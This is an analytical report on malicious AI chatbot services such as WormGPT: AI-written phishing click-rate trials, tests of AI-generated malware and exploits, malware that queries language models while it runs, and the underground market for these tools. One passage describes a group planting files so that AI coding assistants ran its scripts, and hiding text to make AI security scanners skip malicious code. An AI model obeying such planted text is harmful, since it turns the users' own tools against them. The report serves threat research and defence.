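The services did worse than the older phishing on both emails and websites. The email result is less certain. If all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in about one test in forty. But the answers came from only 83 people looking at 30 emails of each kind, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The gap for websites is wider and harder to attribute to chance.

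The main reason seems to be that the services wrote the kind of email people have learned to distrust. About 77% of their emails urgently asked for something such as account details, a password reset or a transfer of funds, compared with 30% of the older emails. Most of the older emails (63%) instead invited the recipient to get in touch or open an attachment such as an invoice, with the theft to follow later. The services' websites had few colours and simple logos, while the older fake sites had livelier designs and more images, and looked more like real sites.

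The requests may be partly to blame. The researchers took them from sellers' advertisements, and a model asked for an urgent password email will write one. The participants were also unusually alert. They knew they were looking for phishing, and they labelled well over a third of the genuine emails as phishing. They saw no sender addresses or links, because the services don't supply them. A strange address often gives a phishing email away, so leaving it out may have made both kinds of phishing email look more convincing than they would in an inbox.

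The quality of the emails varied greatly between services. Lin and colleagues counted how often each service produced a readable email that got past OOPSpam, a spam filter. WolfGPT did so 67% of the time and Evil-GPT 27%, while four of the nine services never did. WolfGPT's emails averaged 67 words, against 196 for the others, so they contained fewer of the words the filter checks for. Higher prices didn't mean better emails, since BadGPT cost $120 a month and never succeeded, while second-placed Evil-GPT cost $10.

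These services ran on models from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what a wrapper around Grok or Gemini can write now.

### Trials in real inboxes

Trials of mainstream models better reflect current services, since many of those services are wrappers around such models. The trials also measure whether people click.

In an early trial, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent emails to 112 volunteers (*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, 2024). GPT-4's emails had a click rate of 30% to 44%, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing and 69% to 79% for emails written by people following a set of rules for persuasive phishing.

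By the end of 2024, models seemed to have caught up with people at writing phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. A toned-down spam email had a click rate of 12%. The rate was 54% both for an email by human experts and for emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote without human help. It was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

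The researchers concluded that the AI performed on par with human experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI's emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The tasks also differed, since the experts wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI researched each person and wrote to them individually. The trial shows that a model with personal information can match a good email written without it.

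Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that gives click rates of up to 54% for "AI-enabled phishing operations" and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These figures match this trial's, which suggests they come from it. If so, they describe a test on about fifty volunteers, not criminal campaigns. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same trial, so it isn't further evidence.

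Reuters (2025) worked with Heiding to test phishing emails on older people. Reporters had five chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. They sent up to three of these to each of 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people clicked. One was an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on an offer of discounts, though he told Reuters he didn't really need one.

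In this trial, 11% of the older participants fell for AI phishing, and this per-person rate is the figure usually quoted. Heiding and Lermen report that 12 of the 268 emails succeeded, or about 4.5%. The security company Proofpoint found a rate of 5.8% for test emails that its clients sent to their own employees, so the hand-picked AI emails did slightly worse than ordinary workplace tests. The two groups of recipients are too different for a close comparison, and the volunteers may have been on their guard because they knew they were in a study of emails. The trial also had no group that received human-written phishing, so it cannot show whether AI made any difference.

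### Personal detail matters more than good prose

A much larger trial helps separate the effect of good writing from that of personal detail. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's security training. They used open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, running on a single graphics card. The models summarised the results of a web search based on each person's email address, then wrote an email tailored to that person.

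For comparison, a senior researcher wrote individual emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each and using the same sort of public information. Other employees received one of two generic emails, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password-reset message based on an old training exercise.

The two generic emails had similar click rates, 3.7% for the AI's and 4.1% for the human's. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside the recipient's own organisation and found that staff opened the human and AI versions, clicked on them and entered data at roughly the same rates. Fluent writing may save a criminal time, but neither trial provides evidence that it alone catches more people.

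Personalised emails written by the models had a click rate of 10.0%, which Czybik and colleagues describe as almost triple the generic rate. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the models could only personalise emails to people they found online, while most of the generic emails went to people with no online information. The researchers also sent the generic AI email to about 300 people with public profiles, and 5.6% to 7.6% of them clicked, depending on how much information was available. Personal detail raised the click rate by roughly half compared with that group.

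More information about the targets did not help either. About 12% of people with small or medium-sized profiles clicked on the personalised emails, but about 6% of those with the largest profiles did. The researchers think the models paraphrased long profiles until the useful details disappeared, though the differences they measured in the text were small. People with large profiles may instead be warier, since they also clicked slightly less on the generic emails.

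The human researcher's emails had a click rate of 24.2%, more than twice that of the models. This seems to contradict the tie between Claude and the human experts, but in this trial the human also wrote to each person individually, and the models were weaker. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the models used in the trial. A criminal with a small downloaded model should therefore expect a result closer to Braunschweig's, and one with a wrapper around a leading model could do better. How much better is unknown, because nobody has repeated the trial with the leading models of 2026.

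| Trial | Recipients | Generic phishing | Emails by AI | Emails by skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails* | 112 | 19% to 28% | 30% to 44% | 69% to 79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54%, personalised | 54%, one email for the group |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | Not tested | 11% of people, 4.5% of emails | Not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.7% by AI, 4.1% by people | 10.0%, personalised | 24.2%, personalised |

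The click rates in different rows are not directly comparable. Staff at Braunschweig knew that a phishing exercise was coming and had instructions to delete suspicious emails, which probably lowered all of their click rates. The student volunteers had signed up to receive emails and had told the researchers what they studied. Click rates also vary widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier trial with 36,699 recipients in which click rates for AI-written phishing exceeded 30%, particularly in small companies.

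### Judging an email is different from clicking on it

In surveys, people judge emails without having to act on them. A survey in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) seems to contradict the Malla study. Its 70 participants rated how suspicious emails looked on a scale from 1 to 5. AI-written phishing scored 2.75 on average, and real phishing from an industry database scored 4.44. The participants who saw the AI-written phishing rated genuine emails as more suspicious than the phishing, at 3.11.

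The genuine emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, which the Malla study had also used. A stranger's office email can easily look odd out of context. Someone had presumably already noticed and reported the phishing from the database, which makes it easy to outdo. The raters were not the people the AI's emails were written for, and they saw only screenshots with the links removed.

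The Malla result can still be right. The services in that study mostly wrote generic demands for passwords or money. The newer models had posts from their targets' social media, and their more personal emails tended to look less suspicious.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested personal detail more directly. They asked 180 working Americans for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote each participant eight phishing emails with varying amounts of this information. Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the email mentioned only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it included all the details. Wrong details had the opposite effect. One participant became suspicious of an email about collecting lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans".

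These participants said they would click 37% of the time, even though they knew every email was simulated phishing. They were probably judging how plausible the email seemed. At Braunschweig, people received the models' personalised emails in their real work inboxes and clicked 10% of the time. People recognised the malicious services' emails in 78% of responses, but for the same reason, this does not imply that they would have clicked in the other 22%.

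### What a campaign earns

A criminal cares about money, and a better click rate can be worth less than it costs. Heiding and colleagues set out a simple model of the trade-off. In slightly simplified form, the expected profit from one email is

*p* × *q* × *m* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the recipient clicks, *q* the chance that a click leads to a payment, *m* the average payment and *c* the cost of the email, including the writer's time. They take *m* as $136 from industry estimates. They found no credible figure for *q* in crime, so they borrowed the median rate at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into revenue, 2.35%. On these assumptions a click is worth 0.0235 × $136, or about $3.20.

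Suppose a gang sends 10,000 emails and gets the click rates found in Braunschweig. Heiding and colleagues estimate that each email costs one cent for domains. Personalising it costs another three cents with a model, or about 64 cents if a person spends seven minutes on it at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage they use.

| Email | Clicks | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 410 | $1,310 | $100 | $1,210 |
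| Personalised by a model | 1,000 | $3,200 | $400 | $2,800 |
| Personalised by a person | 2,420 | $7,730 | $6,480 | $1,250 |

The person's emails bring in the most revenue but only slightly more profit than the generic email, and writing them takes nearly seven months of full-time work. The model's emails get fewer than half as many clicks as the person's but make more than twice the profit. When a model writes the emails, the click rate matters more than the cost, since one more percentage point of clicks is worth about $320 and halving the cost of the model's work saves only $150.

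The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. If the average payment were above about $180 instead of $136, the person's emails would be the most profitable. So it still makes sense to use a person against a company that might pay a large false invoice. If 7% of the same recipients would have clicked on a generic email, as the smaller comparison at Braunschweig suggests, personalising the emails with a model adds only about $660 to the profit.

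Delivery matters too, since the model's campaign would lose about $80 if filters stopped nine out of ten emails. The Braunschweig trial avoided this problem because the university had set its spam filter to accept the sender. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 emails through the university's filter, it flagged only one, so the wording was evidently not a problem, though a criminal's sending address might be.

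Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences. The estimate depends partly on counting 30 minutes of expert labour for every recipient, although in the trial the experts wrote a single email for the whole group. They argue, reasonably, that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied audience, but sending it anyway would lower the click rate while keeping the cost per recipient close to zero.

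They also put the cost of building an automated system at $16,120, mostly for the roughly 260 hours of work it took them. With their own trial's high click rate and the 2.35% conversion rate, a gang would recover that cost after targeting about 10,000 people. With the Braunschweig click rates, it would take about 100,000 emails for the extra profit over generic phishing to cover the cost. A criminal who rents a finished tool avoids most of this expense, which may be a better reason to rent one than the quality of its writing.

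These calculations all leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave out the cost of hosting fake websites and laundering the proceeds. A gang that catches more victims has more stolen accounts to empty and more money to move, so the added time and expense would offset some of the extra income from using the model.

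## Does the malware these models write work?

The malicious services of 2023 could write simple malware, but when researchers tried their exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) on real vulnerable software, none worked. Models have become much better since then, and in 2026 attackers broke into real organisations with AI agents that exploit known flaws. None of those agents was a branded malicious service, though, and the branded products have had much less testing.

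Malware is less forgiving than phishing. An email with a clumsy sentence can still fool someone, whereas one wrong line can stop a program from running. When a report describes a chatbot as writing "working malware", it may mean any of four things:

- The answer looks like code, and isn't a refusal or a general explanation.
- The code compiles, meaning that a computer can translate it into a form it can run.
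- Security software does not recognise the code as malicious.
- The code achieves its purpose on a real target.

Sellers' advertisements usually show only a screenshot of a request and the answer, not whether the malware works. Researchers sometimes score a generated script only by how closely its text matches that of real malware. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) warns that such scores don't measure whether two scripts do the same thing. That study also ran its scripts in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing, but lists the difference between the sandbox and real conditions as its main limitation.

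### What the Malla study measured

Lin and colleagues measured format, compilation and evasion of detection for the nine services they had obtained. They used the 21 requests from sellers' advertisements that asked for malicious code in Python or C/C++, so that software could check the answers. They sent each request three times, for 63 answers per service. The scores below are shares of all 63 answers, and code had to compile to count as evading detection.

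| Service | Backend | Right format | Compiled | Compiled and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CodeGPT | Not fixed (jailbreak prompt) | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
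| MakerGPT | Not fixed (jailbreak prompt) | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These models can fail to produce working code because they refuse requests or because they program badly, and removing refusals only helps with the first problem. EscapeGPT and XXXGPT both ran on GPT-3.5, yet EscapeGPT produced code that compiled two thirds of the time, while XXXGPT did so one time in twenty. GPT-3.5 could evidently write the code, but 86% of XXXGPT's answers contained no code in the right format, probably because its jailbreak often failed. FreedomGPT's uncensored backend almost always supplied code, but less than a quarter of that code compiled.

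Compiling is also weak evidence that a program works, especially in Python, where the check catches little besides syntax errors. A Python program can compile and then fail on its first instruction, for instance because it imports a library that doesn't exist.

### Why escaping detection proves little

To test whether the malware could evade detection, the researchers used VirusTotal, a website that scans an uploaded file with dozens of antivirus programs. The published scores imply that about 207 of the programs written by the nine services compiled, and that VirusTotal flagged only about ten of those. It flagged none of EscapeGPT's programs and one of DarkGPT's, which was ransomware.

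A low VirusTotal detection score could mean that malware is well hidden, but harmless code and malware that would fail when run can also score low. Scanners rely heavily on comparing a file with known malware, and newly written code has no known copy to match. The scores also leave out the protection provided by security software on an office computer, which watches what programs do once they start and may step in when one begins encrypting every document it can find.

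Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 30 programs that had compiled and passed VirusTotal, half from the services and half from the free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT. Four were harmless, doing things like processing text. The others included programs to delete files, steal browser cookies and open a reverse shell, which lets an outsider type commands on the victim's computer. Most of the code that passed was therefore designed to do harm, but with a sample of only 30, the harmless share could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. The study does not report running the other 26 on a protected computer.

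A security company's tests gave a different result from VirusTotal's. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told CyberScoop in *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* that language models may produce malware faster, but that internal tests at Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, found most of it easy to detect. The company sells the detection software, and the article gives no figures. Both results can be right if the company's products monitor how programs behave while VirusTotal mostly inspects files.

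Unit 42 has since analysed 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12, or 3%, had reached computers in ordinary use (McBroom, 2026, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*). Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, concludes that AI has not made malware more successful. The count alone can't support that conclusion, because nobody can tell whether 3% is low without the same figure for malware written by people. Malware collections also contain prototypes and test versions that their developers never sent to anyone. The count does show that the discovery of an AI-linked sample is weak evidence that it infected anyone.

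### Fifty exploits and no break-ins

Lin and colleagues also tested the services' code on real software. Some advertisements showed requests for programs that exploit particular published flaws, and the researchers gave these requests to all nine services. Two of the flaws, both in the open-source call-centre software VICIdial, allow SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the software expects ordinary data. The researchers installed a vulnerable version of VICIdial and ran the exploits against it.

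The services produced 50 exploits for the two flaws, and 22 of them compiled. None changed the database or revealed any data. Only five of the 22 attempted SQL injection. About eight printed a description of the flaw, another eight or so downloaded the web page describing it, and two attacked a different kind of weakness. These categories add up to 23, so the study may have counted one program twice. A user who couldn't read code might have taken any of the 22 for a real exploit, since they compiled and mentioned the right flaw.

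The test is small. Even if the 22 attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 13% would be compatible with 22 failures. But most of these programs did not attempt the attack at all, so bad luck doesn't explain their failure.

The researchers then tried all 39 exploits that had compiled, including 17 for a flaw in a Siemens device they did not own, on WebGoat, a training platform with deliberately vulnerable programs. Seven worked, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT, two of the weaker services in the table, so how often a service's code compiles is a poor guide to whether its attacks work. The services could produce a standard attack that works on a textbook weakness, but could not adapt it to a particular product.

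Each exploit also came from a single chatbot answer. If the code failed, a customer could have pasted the error message back into the chatbot and tried again. The study did not test this, so it may understate what a patient customer could have achieved in 2023.

### WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Unit 42 tested two newer products in late 2025. It asked one of them, WormGPT 4, for a script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer. WormGPT 4 wrote one in PowerShell, a language built into Windows. The script used strong standard encryption, searched the whole main drive by default, and had an optional part for sending stolen data out over Tor. Unit 42 describes the script as functional in its text and as "rudimentary" in a caption. Both descriptions may be fair, because encrypting files is an ordinary task that backup programs also perform.

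KawaiiGPT wrote two scripts on request. One, written in Python for moving from one Linux computer to another inside a network, logs in to the second machine and runs commands there. The other, for stealing email, finds saved messages on a Windows computer and sends them to the attacker as attachments. Unit 42 considers KawaiiGPT's code less complex than WormGPT 4's and concedes that the script for moving between machines is not very new.

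These scripts leave the attacker with most of the work. The attacker still has to get into the victim's network and run the ransomware before security software stops it. To get paid, the attacker also needs a way to unlock the files, since victims have little reason to pay someone who can't. KawaiiGPT's script for moving between machines logs in as a legitimate user, so it needs a valid login. Unit 42 argues that the email script blends in with normal traffic. But it also describes changes an attacker could make to get the script past simple systems that watch for data leaving a company, which suggests that the original might not get past them.

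Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that KawaiiGPT allows "even novice threat actors to deploy a complete ransomware operation", leaving them to concentrate on breaching the target. Having to breach the target is a large exception to "complete", and the article doesn't describe testing any of the scripts on a defended network. AhnLab is more cautious, saying that AI tools help with particular steps but that the core infrastructure of an attack still requires expertise.

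These models do help beginners, though skilled attackers already have better scripts. Piazza points out that a user who doesn't know the term "lateral movement" (moving between machines) can just ask how to find other systems on the network.

### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Malware normally arrives with its instructions already written. A few recent programs instead send a request to a language model from the victim's computer and carry out the instructions it returns. The model is then a working part of the malware, whether or not it also helped write the code.

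An attacker might want malware that queries a model while it runs because the model's answers can vary from one victim to the next, which gives scanners less to recognise. The malware can also respond to what it finds. But it depends on a model that may give a wrong answer, and usually on a supplier that can cut off its access.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists four such programs and separates the experimental ones from those its analysts had seen used in attacks. Google and Cisco Talos described three more in 2026.

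| Program | What the model supplies | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | Scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | Proof of concept |
| PromptFlux | New versions of the malware's own code | Experiment |
| PromptSteal, or LameHug | Commands that collect documents and system details | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| QuietVault | A search for more passwords and keys on the victim's machine | Google saw it in attacks |
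| HonestCue | Code that fetches and starts further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PromptSpy | Taps and swipes on an Android phone | Google describes no victims |
| ClosedQuorum | The choice of what to do next | No confirmed attacks |

PromptSteal was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. The group behind it, APT28, works for the Russian government. The program posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, the program sent requests through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming. It then ran the commands in the reply and sent the results to the attackers.

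The model's contribution was modest. Listing a computer's hardware and copying documents into a folder are routine tasks, and APT28's programmers could have written the commands in advance. Using the model probably helped mainly by keeping the commands out of the file, where a scanner could have found them.

Requests like these also show why such malware has little need for a malicious model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) makes the same point about HonestCue, whose built-in request to Gemini is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know its purpose. An aligned model therefore has no good reason to refuse it. Google suspected that a single developer or small group with limited skills was behind HonestCue, and wrote that it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from AI-enabled malware.

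One version of the PromptFlux malware was supposed to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. In the samples Google examined, however, its developer had switched off the function that installs the new code, and the malware had no way to break into a computer or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected to it.

The developer of PromptSpy seems to have anticipated such a shutdown. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 says that the malware describes the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Its operators can replace the Gemini access keys remotely, so losing one account doesn't necessarily disable it. It also puts an invisible overlay on the "Uninstall" button, so the button seems not to respond. That trick doesn't need a language model, and it may trouble the victim more than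 the AI does. Google found no apps containing PromptSpy in its app store.

ClosedQuorum, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, goes furthest in removing the human operator. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how the program puts the same decision to as many as four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, and carries out the most common answer. Fetterman, who works for Cisco Talos, confirmed the voting mechanism by reading the program. But the public version contained dummy access keys, so Talos never saw it run from start to finish. Talos also connected the developer to forum posts about stolen payment cards, which is some evidence of criminal intent.

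Attackers can also do without their own account by using AI tools the victim has already installed. QuietVault does this to look for secrets its ordinary search missed. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), a group called TeamPCP adapted its malware to plant files where AI coding assistants would read them, which got the assistants to run the group's scripts. The group also hid text in its code meant to make AI security scanners fail or skip the dangerous part.

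Malware could also avoid relying on a supplier by carrying its own model, which would have to be very small. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether open-weight models with fewer than two billion parameters could write working malicious code for use after a break-in. Only Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B was reliable on both of the study's tasks. Models of 360 and 500 million parameters had a little success, and all the models did considerably worse in Lua than in Python.

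Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model would be hard to deliver unnoticed. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it is about 750 megabytes, about 45 times the size of ClosedQuorum. The study does not establish how much this level of compression would degrade the code.

Some lists of "AI malware" include programs that never contact a model. AhnLab, for example, puts CanFail and LongStream in the same category as PromptFlux. Google found both in attacks on Ukrainian organisations, but the attackers had used a model only beforehand, to write harmless filler that disguises the malicious code. LongStream's filler checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Both programs are better evidence that attackers use AI-written code against real targets than that malware has become autonomous.

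### Do the 2023 results still hold?

The scores for format and compiling are out of date because they come from models released in 2023 or earlier. A wrapper around a leading model of 2026 should write code that compiles most of the time, provided its jailbreak works. The failure of all 22 exploits needs re-examining, because newer models have succeeded at similar tasks. For example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

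Attackers have begun to automate the same process. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. When the makers of a popular web application release a security fix, the system compares the old code with the new to find the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it. It was connected to several leading commercial models and some that ran locally. Google says this was part of the first activity it had seen in which attackers found and exploited flaws automatically, "without a human in the loop".

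The server also held data stolen from victims, so its operator had certainly broken into at least one system. It is less clear how much exploit_agent contributed, because the server also contained scripts for guessing passwords, and a note in the settings called the system a "pilot".

In May, Google reported an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular administration tool. The tool's maker didn't yet know about the flaw. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code was full of tutorial-style comments and included an invented severity score. Finding and exploiting such a flaw is much harder than anything in the Malla test, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google's warning to the maker may have prevented the mass attack that the criminals were planning.

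Other attackers have succeeded on a larger scale. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reports that at least three groups used Cairn, an open-source AI platform (not the Cisco Talos research toolkit of the same name), to steal money and keep long-term access to victims' systems. AhnLab describes an attacker who used the AI agent OpenClaw and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to help scan millions of websites for one known flaw. The attacker broke into more than 900 of them.

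Unlike the chatbots of 2023, the software in these cases could act on a target, check the result and try something else. The flaws were often simple or already public. Google notes that such agents currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

Many AI-written exploits still fail. Google complains of large numbers of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't", much like the programs in the Malla study that only printed a description. But an automated attacker loses very little when an attempt fails. Breaking into 900 sites out of millions, a success rate of well under 0.1%, still produced more than 65,000 files of stolen login details.

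It is harder to say how well the branded services would do today. Customers of a chat-only service have to run the code, read the errors and ask again themselves, which an agent does automatically. The coding agent sold with Xanthorox and the attack planner advertised as APEX AI might remove some of that work, but the researchers who described them did not confirm that either works reliably. Sophos did not run the code it got from Luciferus. Lin and colleagues' exploit test is therefore still the most direct evidence on whether a malicious service's code works against real software, and it is now three years old.

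## Who buys these services, and how much do criminals use them?

Most buyers of malicious services seem to be beginners, and the few services with usable records had roughly 12 to 200 paying customers each. Criminals use AI much more widely than these services' customer numbers suggest, but mostly through mainstream models. Security companies and university researchers disagree about how much AI has changed crime, partly because they count different things.

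### What a subscription costs

Eight of the 14 services that Lin and colleagues found in 2023 charged by the month. Prices ranged from $64.98 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BlackHatGPT, and half of the eight cost $90 or less. WormGPT cost €109, or about $120, and EscapeGPT's seller boasted of undercutting it. Other sellers charged a one-time price for a copy, such as $150 for WolfGPT, or charged by the message, such as 78 cents for 50 messages with DarkGPT.

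The researchers considered this cheap compared with conventional malware such as the Charybdis worm, which sold for $399. But Charybdis is a finished program, whereas a chatbot's customers still have to turn the code it writes into an attack.

Ordinary subscriptions have since become cheaper. Oleg Skulkin, who runs the threat intelligence portal of the Russian security company BI.ZONE, told CNews in December 2026 that they usually cost $20 to $50 a month. Premium versions cost $200 to $350, and the most expensive cost $1,000 a month or $3,000 a year. MessiahGPT costs $8 a month, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT для плохих парней* ("ChatGPT for bad guys"). Stolen ChatGPT accounts, which let a criminal use a mainstream chatbot under someone else's name, start at 10 cents, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*.

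| Offer in 2026 | Advertised price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen ChatGPT account | From 10 cents | Muncaster |
| MessiahGPT | $8 a month | Antipov |
| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | ThreatDown |
| An imitation WormGPT | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| Luciferus, on its website | $22 to $47.14 a month | Markovic |
| Luciferus, on the Exploit forum | $35 to $75 a month | Markovic |
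| AI software built to order | $1,500 to over $8,000 | ReliaQuest |

These are asking prices, and Rapid7 warns that takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep them volatile. Prices have fallen since 2023, probably because sellers compete with each other and with free tools such as KawaiiGPT, though the sellers' costs may have fallen too.

Skulkin says the main customers are beginners, who pay to avoid jailbreaking a model or running one themselves. Someone who can already do either has little reason to subscribe.

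### What WormGPT earned

The original WormGPT is the only service whose income outsiders have tried to measure. Lin and colleagues identified two cryptocurrency addresses that it used, one for Bitcoin and one for ether. Payments to such addresses are public. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the two addresses received 84 payments, which the researchers valued at $28,325.

The average payment is therefore $337, almost three times the monthly price. The averages for the two currencies are oddly far apart, at $992 for bitcoin and $27 for ether.

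The dollar figures are almost certainly wrong. The researchers valued 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783, which implies a price of about $111,000 per bitcoin, but bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 that summer. Their figure for ether implies a price of about $640, when ether traded at roughly $1,500 to $1,900. Each published value is very close to the price of one coin in mid-October 2023, when the researchers finished collecting their listings. They may have added up the prices of one bitcoin and one ether by mistake.

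| | Bitcoin | Ether | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 27 | 57 | 84 |
| Coins received | 0.2414 | 2.4116 | |
| Published value | $26,783 | $1,542 | $28,325 |
| Published value per payment | $992 | $27 | $337 |
| Value at summer 2023 prices | $6,000 to $7,200 | $3,600 to $4,600 | $9,700 to $11,800 |
| Corrected value per payment | $220 to $270 | $63 to $80 | $115 to $140 |

The corrected average is close to the price of a one-month subscription, and it fits better with the researchers' statement that they had checked the payments against the selling prices.

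These addresses served 84 customers if each payment came from a different person, fewer if some customers renewed, and 42 if everyone paid twice. SOCRadar reported a price of several thousand dollars or euros for a private version of WormGPT, but the corrected total could include only one or two such sales. The seller may have had other addresses, so these figures are not firm upper limits. Still, about $10,000 is a modest return for such a well-publicised product, especially one that several programmers had worked on.

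The payments also continued for five weeks after Morais closed the service on 8 August, so some of the late customers probably got nothing for their money. WormGPT's online shop was still up in June 2024, ten months after the service closed.

### Cheated and exposed customers

Lin and colleagues paid for ten services and never received three of them, although the sellers' websites promised to email access automatically. Ten purchases are too few to estimate how common fraud is in this market, but other evidence suggests it is widespread. The threat intelligence company KELA found criminals selling each other fake versions of malicious AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%*.

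A cheated buyer can hardly go to the police, but some crime forums settle disputes themselves. Sophos' *AI in the underground* notes that people have taken complaints about ApexDev, the seller of APEX AI, to forum arbitration. All of these disputes seem to have been resolved, and ApexDev has stayed in business.

Customers may also find their own details for sale or free to download. On 10 February 2026, a BreachForums user posted what they claimed was the full database of wormgpt.ai, a public site with no proven link to the original WormGPT. It supposedly covered more than 19,000 users and included email addresses, payment data and subscription records. The operators have not confirmed the leak. Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* reports that the news site Cybernews judged that a sample of the data looked consistent with real user records.

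SOCRadar first reported the leak as alleged, in *What's Out There About You on the Dark Web?* Its later article says the exposed users had paid for the tool. That goes too far even if the leak is real, because a user database normally includes everyone who registered, including those who only wanted to try the free version or write an article about it.

Just under 5% of accounts had a paid subscription in the leaked service that Positive Technologies examined. CNews identifies the service as a WormGPT but doesn't say which of the many it is. At that rate, 19,000 users would include fewer than 1,000 paying customers. At the usual prices Skulkin gives, the leaked service's 200 or so subscribers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month if they all subscribed at the same time.

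### The case for rapid growth

Security companies that report rapid growth mostly count online posts. KELA monitored crime forums in 2024 and found that mentions of malicious AI tools and tactics rose by 219%, while discussion of jailbreaking mainstream chatbots rose by 52%. Infosecurity Magazine quotes KELA's Yael Kishon calling this "a seismic shift in the cyber threat landscape", but gives only percentages, not the number of posts.

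Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, found a much steeper increase. Its researchers looked at 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets, and counted 38 posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, a 39-fold rise. Cynthia Kaiser, who leads the company's ransomware research and used to be a deputy director in the FBI's cyber division, told a conference in June that the sellers now offered free tiers and automated sales through Telegram bots. The number of criminals using the tools almost certainly didn't grow as fast as the advertising, which can multiply quickly, especially once bots do the posting.

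Some evidence of growth also comes from researchers with nothing to sell. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a large university archive of crime forums for threads that mention AI. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to early December 2025, and 175,290 when they extended the search to July 2026. Taken at face value, new threads averaged about 2,600 a month in the first period and about 11,000 a month after it. The search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", and the archive may have gained forums in the meantime, so the true increase could be much smaller.

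Lin and colleagues provide one of the few measures of how much people use these services rather than discuss them. In 2023, the malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with about 3,800 for 100 popular ordinary ones. But the researchers' test for a malicious chatbot was easy to meet, and many users may just have wanted a chatbot that would talk about anything.

### Why mentions are not use

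A count of mentions can include advertisements, news stories, requests for free copies and warnings that a product is a scam. A few busy sellers can also account for much of the count. One vendor posted 11 of the 25 advertisements for malicious services that Lin and colleagues found in 2023.

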